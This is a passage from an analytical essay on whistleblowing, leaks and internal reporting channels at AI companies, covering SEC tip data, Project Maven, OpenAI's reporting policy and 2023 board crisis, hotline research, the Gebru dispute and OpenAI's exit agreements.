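Severity and fear probably have effects in the same direction at AI companies as elsewhere, but the size of those effects may be quite different. Oelrich asked about fraud and corruption, which nearly everyone considers wrong. AI staff often disagree about whether there is a danger at all, so the strength of the evidence may matter more to them. Oelrich also did not ask where people had reported, so the results don't show why someone would go to a newspaper rather than a compliance officer.

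### Whether people try the company first

The best figures come from the SEC, which pays people whose tips lead to successful enforcement actions with penalties above $1 million. The SEC (2022) reported that about 60% of the people who received awards in fiscal year 2021 were current or former insiders. Of those insiders, more than 75% had first raised their concerns internally or understood that a supervisor or compliance staff already knew. Mazzella and Schulman's *Record-Breaking Year for Whistleblowers Suggests Disconnect In Internal Reporting* estimates that roughly 16 of about 65 insiders went straight to the SEC. In earlier years, more than 80% of insiders had tried the company first.

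There are no newer figures. Platt (2023) noted in *Going Dark(er)* that the SEC had published this figure every year since 2014 but dropped it without explanation from its report for 2022. It is also missing from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

The 75% figure suggests that most insiders who won SEC awards were not trying to take their employers by surprise. It can't show that employees go outside only after the company has failed them, though people often cite it as proof of that. It leaves out people who gave up and people whose company fixed the problem, who would have had no reason to contact the SEC. It also includes insiders who said nothing internally because they thought the right people already knew. And the SEC may pay a larger award to someone who reported internally, an incentive that AI staff with a safety concern usually lack.

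Evidence about tips to the SEC is less informative about leaks to the press. The SEC receives tips in confidence, can investigate them and may pay for them, while a reporter can only publish. An AI researcher whose company ignores her may have no similar agency to turn to, particularly if the danger she sees breaks no law.

Surveys of AI staff would be more relevant, but few results have been published. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes three anonymous replies to a survey by the group now called AIWI, but doesn't give the number of respondents or any percentages. One employee expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another thought talking anonymously to journalists might work best for urgent and serious concerns, but would have preferred a more structured channel. A third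 had not known of any government channel and believed that using one would have broken a confidentiality agreement.

Campaigners for stronger protection chose these three examples, so the replies are not evidence of how common such beliefs are. The belief in the third reply may well have been wrong, at least for reports of illegal conduct. An employee who doesn't know this would think the only choices are to tell the company, tell the press or stay silent, so ignorance of the law could cause leaks.

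Employees may also be waiting for each other. Wilson and colleagues describe how ten more Boeing employees went public after the death of whistleblower Joshua Dean. Each had seen safety hazards without knowing about the others, and Wilson and colleagues think Boeing would have found it harder to dismiss them as a group. AI companies that compartmentalize sensitive work may create the same situation, with several employees each holding part of the evidence and none confident enough to use it.

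### Project Maven

The 2018 dispute over Project Maven at Google is probably the clearest case of technology staff exposing an unclassified part of a government programme.

The US Defense Department created Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to video from military drones. The drones recorded far more footage than analysts could watch, so the software would pick out vehicles, people and other objects. The project was public, but Google did not announce its role when it joined in September 2017 through another contractor.

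In late February 2018, information about the work spread on an internal Google mailing list, and some employees were furious. On March 6, Gizmodo revealed Google's involvement, citing people familiar with the project. Google confirmed it was supplying software to help the military recognise objects in unclassified footage. It said the software flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses only".

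Employees then wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking Google to cancel the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". They argued that the work would damage Google's reputation and its ability to recruit, and that Google could not pass the moral responsibility to others. The *New York Times* published the letter on April 4, after more than 3,100 employees had signed it.

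Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, tried to reassure staff by telling them that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons and that the contract was worth only $9 million. By mid-May about a dozen employees had resigned, Gizmodo reported. Around the end of the month, reporters published details of leaked internal emails in which Google staff expected the work to grow to as much as $250 million a year. In another email, Fei-Fei Li, a senior scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues to avoid any mention of AI when they announced the contract.

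On June 1, Greene told employees that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons but allowed other military work. The Defense Department continued Maven with other companies, and in February 2025 Google dropped the pledge about weapons.

Nearly every condition that encourages disclosure was present. Staff thought no issue could be more serious, because it might involve killing people. The evidence was strong, and Google could not plausibly deny the contract. Thousands of employees could read the internal discussions, which made a leaker hard to identify. Reporters were eager for the story, and engineers with Google on their CVs could easily find other jobs. The information was unclassified, so the leakers had no reason to fear prosecution under the Espionage Act.

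The first leak came too early to be explained by a long failure of internal channels. Gizmodo published its story only about a week after the news spread inside Google, and before the letter to Pichai. That explanation fits the later leaks better, because by then managers had answered the objections in a way that many employees didn't believe. The emails about revenue mattered because they contradicted the reassurance that the contract was small.

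Whether the leakers were whistleblowers depends on what "illegitimate" means. Google was doing lawful work for an elected government, and a supporter of the project could say that employees who objected should have resigned or campaigned against it as citizens. The employees thought Google had no authority to involve them in warfare without telling them. Their strongest argument concerned the secrecy, since they could hardly object to a contract they did not know about.

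### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

Damaging information can get out even when nobody is in immediate danger, as a quieter dispute at OpenAI in 2025 shows. Tom Cunningham, an OpenAI economist, left in September. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises reporting by WIRED, he wrote in an internal farewell message that the economics team was caught between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team left.

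Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message, also seen by WIRED, that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that people expected it to "take agency for the outcomes" because it was putting AI into the world as well as studying it. Anonymous sources said that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research about economic harms such as job losses and preferred favourable findings, such as an estimate that its products saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist.

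The public evidence does not show who was right. A company can expand its research and still discourage inconvenient results, and a departing economist may mistake ordinary editorial caution for censorship. Kwon's message fits either explanation. A draft paper that managers had refused to publish would be better evidence than any of the messages.

Cunningham combined voice and exit but kept the dispute inside the company. Other people seem to have taken it to WIRED. They would have run fairly little risk if, as seems likely, many colleagues had received the messages. The information was embarrassing rather than dangerous, and no competitor could have used it to copy a model. The problem was also less severe than a skipped safety test, so the low risk to the leakers may explain the leak better than the importance of the issue does.

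When Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, left in October 2024, he said that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. A researcher's career depends partly on publishing, so a limit on publication gives even a contented employee a reason to leave. Someone with a finding that the company won't release will also be tempted to tell a reporter about it.

### Why governments tolerate leaks of classified material

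Classified information often leaks even though leaking it can lead to years in prison, so weak penalties alone don't explain leaks. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, Pozen tries to explain why American governments complain so loudly about leaks but punish so few of them.

The standard explanations for why governments prosecute few leakers are that investigators cannot find the source, that a trial would reveal more secrets, and that prosecutions would threaten the freedom of the press. Pozen thinks these explanations are incomplete, because a government that wanted to stop leaks could do more, such as revoking more security clearances or fining people without a criminal trial. Pozen argues that presidents and senior officials tolerate leaks because they benefit from them.

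The most original claim in the argument is that some real leaks have to go unpunished for plants, the disclosures that officials have approved, to work. A plant is useful because readers cannot tell whether the government is behind it. If the government punished every unauthorised leak, readers would know that any unpunished disclosure was official and would trust it less. Senior officials also leak a great deal themselves and would not welcome strict enforcement. Congress, the press and the public may accept more secrecy if they expect serious abuses to come out anyway.

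Some leakers are tolerated more than others. Chelsea Manning, a junior soldier who gave hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks, received a 35-year sentence in 2013, though President Obama later shortened it. A senior official who discusses a secret programme with a trusted reporter runs a much smaller risk. The expected penalty depends on how severe the punishment is and how likely it is, and the likelihood varies with who the leaker is and how much they release.

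Some of this applies to AI companies. Executives brief reporters before product launches, so a company that fired everyone who talked to the press might have to fire some of its own executives. A company may also seem more trustworthy if its staff can criticise it. When Anthropic employees publicly agreed with much of Coxon's warning and kept their jobs, outsiders had some reason to think that other staff could speak publicly too.

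But a company can punish a leaker much more easily than a government can. In the United States it can usually dismiss an employee without a trial, proof beyond reasonable doubt, or revealing any secrets in public. The penalty is milder than prison but more likely. A company also has less need to reassure a legislature that its secrets are under control. Under Pozen's theory, AI companies therefore have a reason to tolerate criticism and friendly briefings, but not much reason to tolerate the leak of an internal test record.

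### The bargaining power of scarce researchers

Dismissal hurts less when an employee has good options elsewhere, and in 2026 the best AI researchers had many. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for them in 2025 had pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Their employers also gave them favourable terms for receiving shares and a lot of freedom to post opinions on X. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives had to prioritise safety and accept regulation if they wanted to keep such people.

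Researchers used this power inside their companies as well as in public. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, abandoned a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI then supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

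It is hard to know how much of this the researchers caused. OpenAI told Curi that its positions depended on what it was seeing in its own technology. People close to the companies said executives were also reacting to safety incidents and a political backlash, and expected some regulation whatever they did. A source close to the Trump administration thought researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington, while a White House official called the company an incredible partner. Both employees and the officials annoyed with them have a reason to exaggerate the employees' influence.

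Bargaining power could lead to more disclosures or fewer. A researcher who can get another job tomorrow risks less by going public, but managers are also more likely to listen to her. In the invented example, suppose she becomes so valuable that her chance of success inside rises from 40% to 70%, while what she would lose by going public falls from 60 to 30. Reporting inside is then worth 60 and going public only 20, so she stays inside. If the company stops listening to her anyway, she is much more likely to go public than a colleague who would still lose 60. Companies with powerful researchers might therefore see few public disputes while they keep making concessions, and then several at once if they stop.

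This power also has limits, as OpenAI's dismissal of the three safety researchers showed. The company seems to have accepted open argument about its policies but not what it regarded as a breach of trust over information, so an employee with enough influence to change a political donation may still lose her job over a document.

Some people at AI companies can leave more easily than others. A famous scientist can quit and quickly raise money for a new company, but a contractor who labels training data or an engineer whose visa depends on the company cannot. Those people may see problems that the scientist never does.

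## Whether internal channels and boards keep disputes from becoming public

Contractors and engineers on work visas have the most to lose by going public, so they depend most on internal channels. Among frontier AI companies, OpenAI has published the most detailed rules for these channels.

### One concern at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 12, 2026) applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Misconduct means breaking a law or company policy, including deliberately violating a safety policy. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society.

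Suppose the engineer from the earlier invented case, who found a flaw in a test environment a week before a test, works at OpenAI. OpenAI would prefer her to settle a safety concern like this in ordinary technical discussions, but she can take it to the Compliance team at any time, directly or through the Integrity Line, a hotline the team manages.

The hotline lets her exchange messages with Compliance without giving her name, and OpenAI says it cannot use metadata to identify her. Her manager could still guess who filed the report if, for example, four people know about the flaw and only she has argued about it. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) forbade staff to try to identify an anonymous reporter. The main text of the 2026 version contains no such ban, although OpenAI promises to respect a request for anonymity.

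Compliance then discusses the concern with subject experts. It may conclude that the right people are already handling it, or it may pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The aim is to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI stresses that this is not a formal investigation. The engineer could therefore learn that her manager knew about the flaw and had the authority to run the test anyway, without anyone deciding whether the manager was right.

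Compliance tells her when the review is over, but the policy sets no deadline for that. The promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and to give an update within 30 days appear only in the misconduct procedure.

An employee would get a real investigation if managers had knowingly skipped a check that company policy required. An investigator from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security would gather documents, interview people and agree on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". The employee would hear as much about the outcome as privacy and legal obligations allowed.

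If a report concerned a senior executive, OpenAI would check for conflicts of interest before choosing an investigator, but its policy describes no separate route for such reports. The policy also does not guarantee that the board will learn of a report. OpenAI "may" notify the board's Audit Committee of serious misconduct, and Compliance escalates safety concerns "as appropriate". The employees who run the channel therefore decide what most directors learn from it, except for what SB 53 requires the company to share with them.

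AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rates the policy as the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the previous version, and found that the new one addressed eight of them at least partly. AIWI still found no way to appeal, no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for someone who disagrees with an outcome, and little evidence that Compliance is independent of the executives.

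The policy also lists media leaks as misconduct, so the team that receives the engineer's concern also receives reports about leakers. Someone who is already thinking of calling a reporter may not want to identify herself to that team. But OpenAI also tells staff that they may go to an outside authority without notifying the company, and mentions the California attorney general's hotline, so it probably isn't trying to keep all complaints internal.

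### What the other companies publish

Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the published part covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety framework. Staff can report anonymously through software from NAVEX, a company that sells hotlines. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then co-founder Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Both are part of management. At the time, Anthropic had not published its separate policies on other misconduct.

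In July 2026 Anthropic described three channels for safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for general suggestions, and the anonymous channel for breaches of the framework. The engineer could post in the forum under her own name. To report anonymously, she would probably have to show that the flaw broke a commitment.

Google told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, that its code of conduct is public and that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing (Future of Life Institute, *Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). xAI said its policy was not public because it "only applies to xAI employees" (Future of Life Institute, *Survey Responses*, 2025). This is a poor reason, because people deciding whether to work at xAI would like to know what happens to staff who complain, and describing who reads complaints gives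 nothing away to a competitor.

| Company | Has it published a procedure for AI safety concerns? | Who receives an anonymous report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Compliance |
| Anthropic | Partly, for breaches of its safety framework | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president |
| Google DeepMind | No, only Google's general code of conduct | Not public |
| Meta | No, only a general code of conduct | Not public |
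| Microsoft | Apparently no separate one, but its safety framework points staff to its general channels | The company's general integrity hotline |
| xAI | No | Not public |

The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI follow AIWI's assessment from January 2026. AIWI left Microsoft out of its comparison.

### Outside ratings

The Future of Life Institute has scored companies on whether they say clearly that secrecy agreements cannot stop staff from reporting safety problems. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google each scored 7, and Meta and xAI each scored 0.

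A broader assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median score for governance, which includes audits and board oversight, was 20%, but a company that matched the best company on each criterion would score 75%. This gap was the widest of the four areas assessed, and closing it requires no scientific breakthrough.

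Both ratings measure what companies have published, so a company scores badly if its good system is unpublished and scores well even if nobody follows its excellent policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) comes closer to measuring what companies do, by listing disputes over retaliation at each one. But a company with no known disputes may have treated its staff well or frightened them into silence, and an old company with 100,000 employees will have a longer list than a new one with 1,000.

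### Do hotlines work?

The largest study of internal reporting covers ordinary companies. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 companies listed on American stock exchanges. They tested whether a company that receives many reports later has more legal trouble, because it has more problems, or less, because it fixes them early. Companies with more reports later had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts.

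The effects were modest. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, a 2018 version of the study found that a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the internal whistleblowing system was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and 9.1% less paid in settlements. In Security Magazine, Welch gave larger figures of 6.9% and 20.4%.

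These results do not show that hotlines prevented any lawsuits. Suppose hotlines have no effect. Companies with decent managers receive 20 reports a year, because staff trust them, and face two lawsuits, because they treat people well. Companies with bullying managers receive 10 reports and face four lawsuits. A researcher would find that the companies with twice as many reports had half as many lawsuits, but persuading the bullied staff to use the hotline would not prevent any lawsuits. Stubben and Welch controlled for related characteristics of the companies, but it is hard to control for how well managers treat their staff. A company could produce better evidence by improving its hotline in randomly chosen offices first and comparing them with the rest.

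Also, hardly any of the reports in the study can have been about a technology that might endanger the public. About 55% concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 8% workplace safety, and fewer than 1% accounting.

The data came from NAVEX, which has an obvious interest in the answer. NAVEX Global's press release, *Independent Ground-Breaking Research Shows Strong Return on Investment for Whistleblower Hotline Use* (2018), says that the researchers approached the company and that nobody on the team was paid. It also mentions fewer reports to regulators and other authorities, which would be more direct evidence of whether disputes stay inside the company, but the abstract of the published paper mentions only lawsuits and fines.

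NAVEX Global's *Hotlines & Headlines* (2019) comes closest to measuring whether internal channels keep disputes out of the press. It compares companies' hotline use with the number of negative stories about them in publications such as the *Wall Street Journal*. NAVEX says active hotlines can reduce negative coverage by up to 46%. That figure compares companies in the second-highest tenth for hotline use, which had about 7 negative stories, with those in the second-lowest tenth, which had about 13. Comparing the top fifth with the bottom fifth gives a difference of about 35%. Both figures are correlations, and most negative business stories, such as those about missed profit forecasts, have nothing to do with leaks.

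For *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) contacted company hotlines to see how they responded. An earlier version, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), describes the method in detail. Soltes drew a random sample of 250 companies from 685 large American ones and prepared four enquiries, about manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. Soltes sent the enquiries online to nearly all of the companies, in random order over two months, and gave each company two weeks to answer. Soltes also tested phone lines and web links.

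A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced messages back or a link to the wrong page. An employee who answered one hotline told the caller it was the wrong number, then used caller ID to call back and offer to take an anonymous report. Another company's anonymous hotline accepted emails only from company accounts. About 13% of the companies discouraged anonymity outright, and these companies were more likely to have characteristics that predict weak financial controls.

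About 90% of the companies that received an enquiry replied in time. The quality of their replies is harder to judge. In the bribery case, a city council member with influence over the company's planning applications wanted to use its car park for a child's school. Most companies asked for more information, but 46 gave a direct answer, split almost evenly between yes and no.

Soltes never learned how a company would have resolved a real complaint, because the enquiries asked for advice about hypothetical conduct and Soltes did not answer follow-up questions. Large companies probably have better hotlines than small ones. The study shows that companies often fail to notice a broken hotline, but not whether a working one reduces leaks. An AI company could check its own hotline cheaply by having an outsider send test reports a few times a year.

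### Boards, auditors and ethics boards

Complaints made to a hotline go to people who work for the chief executive, whereas an independent board committee can overrule the chief executive. In 2024 OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee the power to delay a release. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects some of the directors and can eventually appoint a majority. But a committee can still approve a release in good faith if nobody told it about a failed test.

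An internal audit team, which answers to the board rather than to the managers it examines, can help directors learn what managers have not told them. It doesn't have to wait for a complaint. It could check whether the promised tests took place, whether their results reached the directors, and whether the hotline works. Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on internal audit. An audit can fail because managers restrict what the auditors may look at, or because the auditors don't understand the tests. Audits are also better at finding violations of rules than at finding whether the rules themselves are adequate. Auditors can also frighten employees, and the Journal of Accountancy warns that companies can set up hotlines and audits of fraud complaints in ways that make employees less willing to report.

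Some companies also have an ethics board of outside experts. A named contact on such a board could help an employee who isn't sure whether a worry deserves a formal complaint. The contact might tell her that the problem is well known and harmless, or help her describe it in a way that managers can't dismiss. But most ethics boards can only advise. In 2022 most members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, opposed a trial of Taser-armed drones. After a school shooting in Texas, the chief executive announced plans for such drones anyway. Axon paused the project only after nine members resigned publicly in protest.

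### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had far more power than an ethics board, but the dispute still became one of the most public in the industry's history. The nonprofit board that controlled the company at the time consisted of Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

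That autumn Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, told the outside directors about problems with Altman's leadership. Sutskever sent them a 52-page memo as a disappearing email, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Murati later told staff that directors had approached her, and that she had told them only what she had already told Altman.

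The directors had complaints of their own. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey later reported that Altman told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the records, she found approval for only one. On another occasion, a director learned of a test of the model in India that had gone ahead without the panel's approval from an employee who asked about it in a corridor, rather than at a board meeting.

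On November 17, 2023, Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever and Murati, had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned as chief executive within a week, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

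The executives' concerns reached directors with the power to act, but the directors then used the one power certain to attract the world's attention without preparing an explanation. Reporters looked for an explanation, and people on every side offered one. Staff didn't understand the decision and also had a financial reason to oppose it, because a planned sale of employees' shares depended on the company staying intact.

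Sutskever's October 2025 testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which soon became public, showed how weak the preparation for Altman's dismissal had been. Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Most of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and he had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned. He kept the memo from Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the problems disappear. He also said that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic the day after the dismissal, and he called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

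OpenAI's new board had meanwhile received a review by the law firm WilmerHale. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the old board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. This is compatible with much of what Toner said, since directors who are given inaccurate information about safety processes will stop trusting whoever supplies it. OpenAI did not publish the full review, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the evidence. Along with the summary, the board announced a new anonymous hotline for staff.

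An investigation like WilmerHale's would have been more useful before the dismissal, when it could have tested Sutskever's second-hand claims and given the directors facts to present to staff. It might also have alerted Altman and given him time to win over the board, as Sutskever feared. The directors would probably still have done better to take that risk, since moving fast and in secret did not prevent Altman's return.

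### Timnit Gebru and research review at Google

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* lists Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru among well-known conflicts between technology companies and their critics. Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020, she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their environmental impact and the biases they learn from text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it.

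Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said the paper went to internal review a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored relevant research. Gebru wanted to know who had objected and exactly what they had said. She set conditions for staying at the company and criticised Google in an email to an internal group. In early December Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. She said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

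About 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,000 other people signed a protest letter. The paper became one of the best known in its field, partly because of the attempt to stop it.

Review before publication is normal, and Dean's complaints may have been sound. But Gebru could not answer critics whose names she didn't know, and she had nobody independent to appeal to. A ruling by two outside experts within a fortnight might have settled whether the paper was good enough. Whether Google should publish research unflattering to its own products would have been harder to settle, and staff had reason to suspect that this was the real issue. Later that month Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for sensitive topics, and that a manager had told researchers on another paper to "strike a positive tone".

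### Resolving concerns or suppressing them

A company can have fewer leaks because it addresses its employees' concerns or because it makes them afraid to speak. It can address a concern by fixing the problem or by explaining convincingly why there isn't one. Suppression ranges from threats to milder forms, such as leaving hotline calls unanswered. The number of leaks doesn't show whether a company is addressing concerns or suppressing them, at least until an accident or a lawsuit reveals what staff knew.

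Most whistleblowers try the company first, and a company can hardly punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. This helps explain a common statistic, which AIWI cites from research by Kohn and colleagues, that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. The share of internal reporters who suffer retaliation would be a more useful measure of how risky internal channels are.

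AIWI wants companies to publish the number of reports they receive, the share that are anonymous, how often retaliation follows, and how satisfied the whistleblowers are. Anthropic has promised to monitor its channel through internal and external reviews, and has informally given METR some information about how the channel is used. The table lists other measures.

| Measure | If the company resolves concerns | If it suppresses them | How it can mislead |
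|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | Steady or rising | Very few | More problems also produce more reports |
| Share of reports that are anonymous | Low or falling | High | Some people prefer anonymity even where they are safe |
| Share of reports that lead to a change or a reasoned reply | High | Low | The company marks its own work unless an outsider checks a sample |
| Reporters' pay, promotions and departures after two years | Similar to their colleagues' | Worse | The numbers are small, and nobody can track anonymous reporters |
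| Staff who tell a confidential survey that they saw a problem and kept quiet | Few | Many | Frightened staff may not trust the survey |
| Warnings that came before a serious incident | The company acted on them | The company ignored them, or nobody dared to give one | Any incident looks more predictable afterwards |

NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) found a median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025 across 4,052 organisations, or about 80 a year for a company with 5,000 staff. An AI company of that size that received only three should not take the low number as a good sign. It should also count safety concerns separately, because 80 reports about expenses and rude managers would not show whether researchers feel able to report a dangerous model.

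The record of earlier warnings is probably the most informative measure, because a company cannot improve it by discouraging reports. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, an investigator could have asked whether anyone at OpenAI had reported a weakness in the test environment beforehand, who read the report, and what they did about it. If nobody had reported one, the investigator could have asked the engineers in confidence whether any of them had noticed it and, if so, why they said nothing.

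## Whether secrecy agreements and dismissals prevent disclosure

Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, takes this account from a letter by House Democrats, who cited the *New York Times*. The lawmakers noted that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in its August 31 reply to an earlier letter from one of them, Representative Greg Casar.

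Anyone at OpenAI who knew of those warnings and wanted to make them public had reasons to keep quiet. An AI company can sue or dismiss people who talk, and can sometimes threaten to take away shares they have already earned. It can also arrange its work so that few people know enough to disclose anything important.

### How companies raise the cost of speaking

A confidentiality agreement deters people partly because nobody can be sure how a court would read it. A judge might refuse to enforce it against an engineer who revealed a dangerous test, but the engineer would have to pay lawyers to find out, and the company can afford a longer case.

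A non-disparagement agreement also covers opinions like Coxon's and facts that everyone knows. A confidentiality agreement already covers model weights and attack methods, so security is a poor reason for adding a non-disparagement agreement.

A company's control over vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights that an employee has already earned, can be more frightening than a lawsuit. Suppose a former employee holds $2 million in vested equity and thinks there is a 5% chance that the company would cancel it if she published a critical essay. Her expected loss from publishing is $100,000. That risk can deter her even if the company never cancels anyone's equity. A private company may also decide who can take part when it organises a sale of staff shares, and anyone it excludes still owns her shares but can't turn them into cash.

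Limiting access means fewer people can leak something, and it makes a leaker easier to find. An investigator can interview everyone who knew about a failed test much more easily if four people knew than if 400 did. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its security after accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying its models. Staff on one sensitive project had to check that a colleague belonged to the same "tent" before discussing it in shared offices.

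### Leak investigations

AI companies have become more open about looking for leakers. In February 2025 Meta told *The Verge* that it had dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company and expected to dismiss more. A year later *The Information* reported that OpenAI's security staff were using a special version of ChatGPT to find leakers. Staff gave it a news story, and it searched internal documents and messages to find where the leaked information had appeared and who could have seen it.

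Searching for a leaker by checking who had access to a document also turns up people who didn't leak it. If a search narrows 200 readers of a memo down to 10 and one of them is the source, the other nine are innocent. Some of the nine may be safety researchers, whose work gives them a reason to read alarming documents, and they may respond to being suspected by reading fewer of them.

Companies can also investigate beyond their own systems. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the personal phones of the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026.

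### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them to reveal its existence or ever criticise the company. Their equity documents gave them 60 days to sign a release of legal claims or lose their vested units, which for many were worth more than everything else they owned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement for departing employees, although he believed that refusing would cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. The *New York Times* valued the equity at around $1.7 million.

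The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in *Vox* on May 17. The next day Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. On May 22 Piper published company documents that made his claim not to have known harder to believe. Altman's signature was on incorporation papers, dated April 2023, that gave the company broad power to take back former employees' equity or keep them from selling it. Piper also reported that the company had given some people only seven days to sign their exit papers and had resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer.

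The papers show that the power over equity was part of the company's structure and had not come from an overzealous human resources department. They do not prove that Altman lied, because a person can sign a long legal document without noticing one clause.

The following day, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their promises not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual, and removed the clause from its standard exit papers.

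Whistleblowers then complained to the SEC, in a letter that the *Washington Post* reported in July. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations, required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities, and made staff give up the rewards that the law offers whistleblowers. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures and that it had already changed its exit process. That reply addresses employees who left after the change, but not the agreements' earlier effect, which the SEC's rule concerns. The SEC had set a close precedent in 2023, when it fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million, partly for withholding departing employees' deferred compensation until they declared that they had filed no complaints with the government.

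Two Democratic members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, wrote to Altman after the staff warnings of June 2024. They quoted his statement to the Senate that it was "vital" for AI companies to meet safety requirements, including external testing before release.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling superintelligence, in April 2024. *The Information* reported that the reason was an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner described the dismissal on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast two months later.

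By his account, the supposed leak was a document about the safety and security measures that future AI would require. He had checked it for sensitive material and then shared it with three outside researchers for feedback, which he called normal practice. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He did not consider this a secret. OpenAI had announced in 2023 that it was giving his team four years to solve its problem.

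Aschenbrenner thought OpenAI had really dismissed him over a different memo. In it, he had written that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets, and he sent it to board members after a security incident. He said that the company formally warned him for this, and later told him the memo was why it was dismissing him instead of warning him again.

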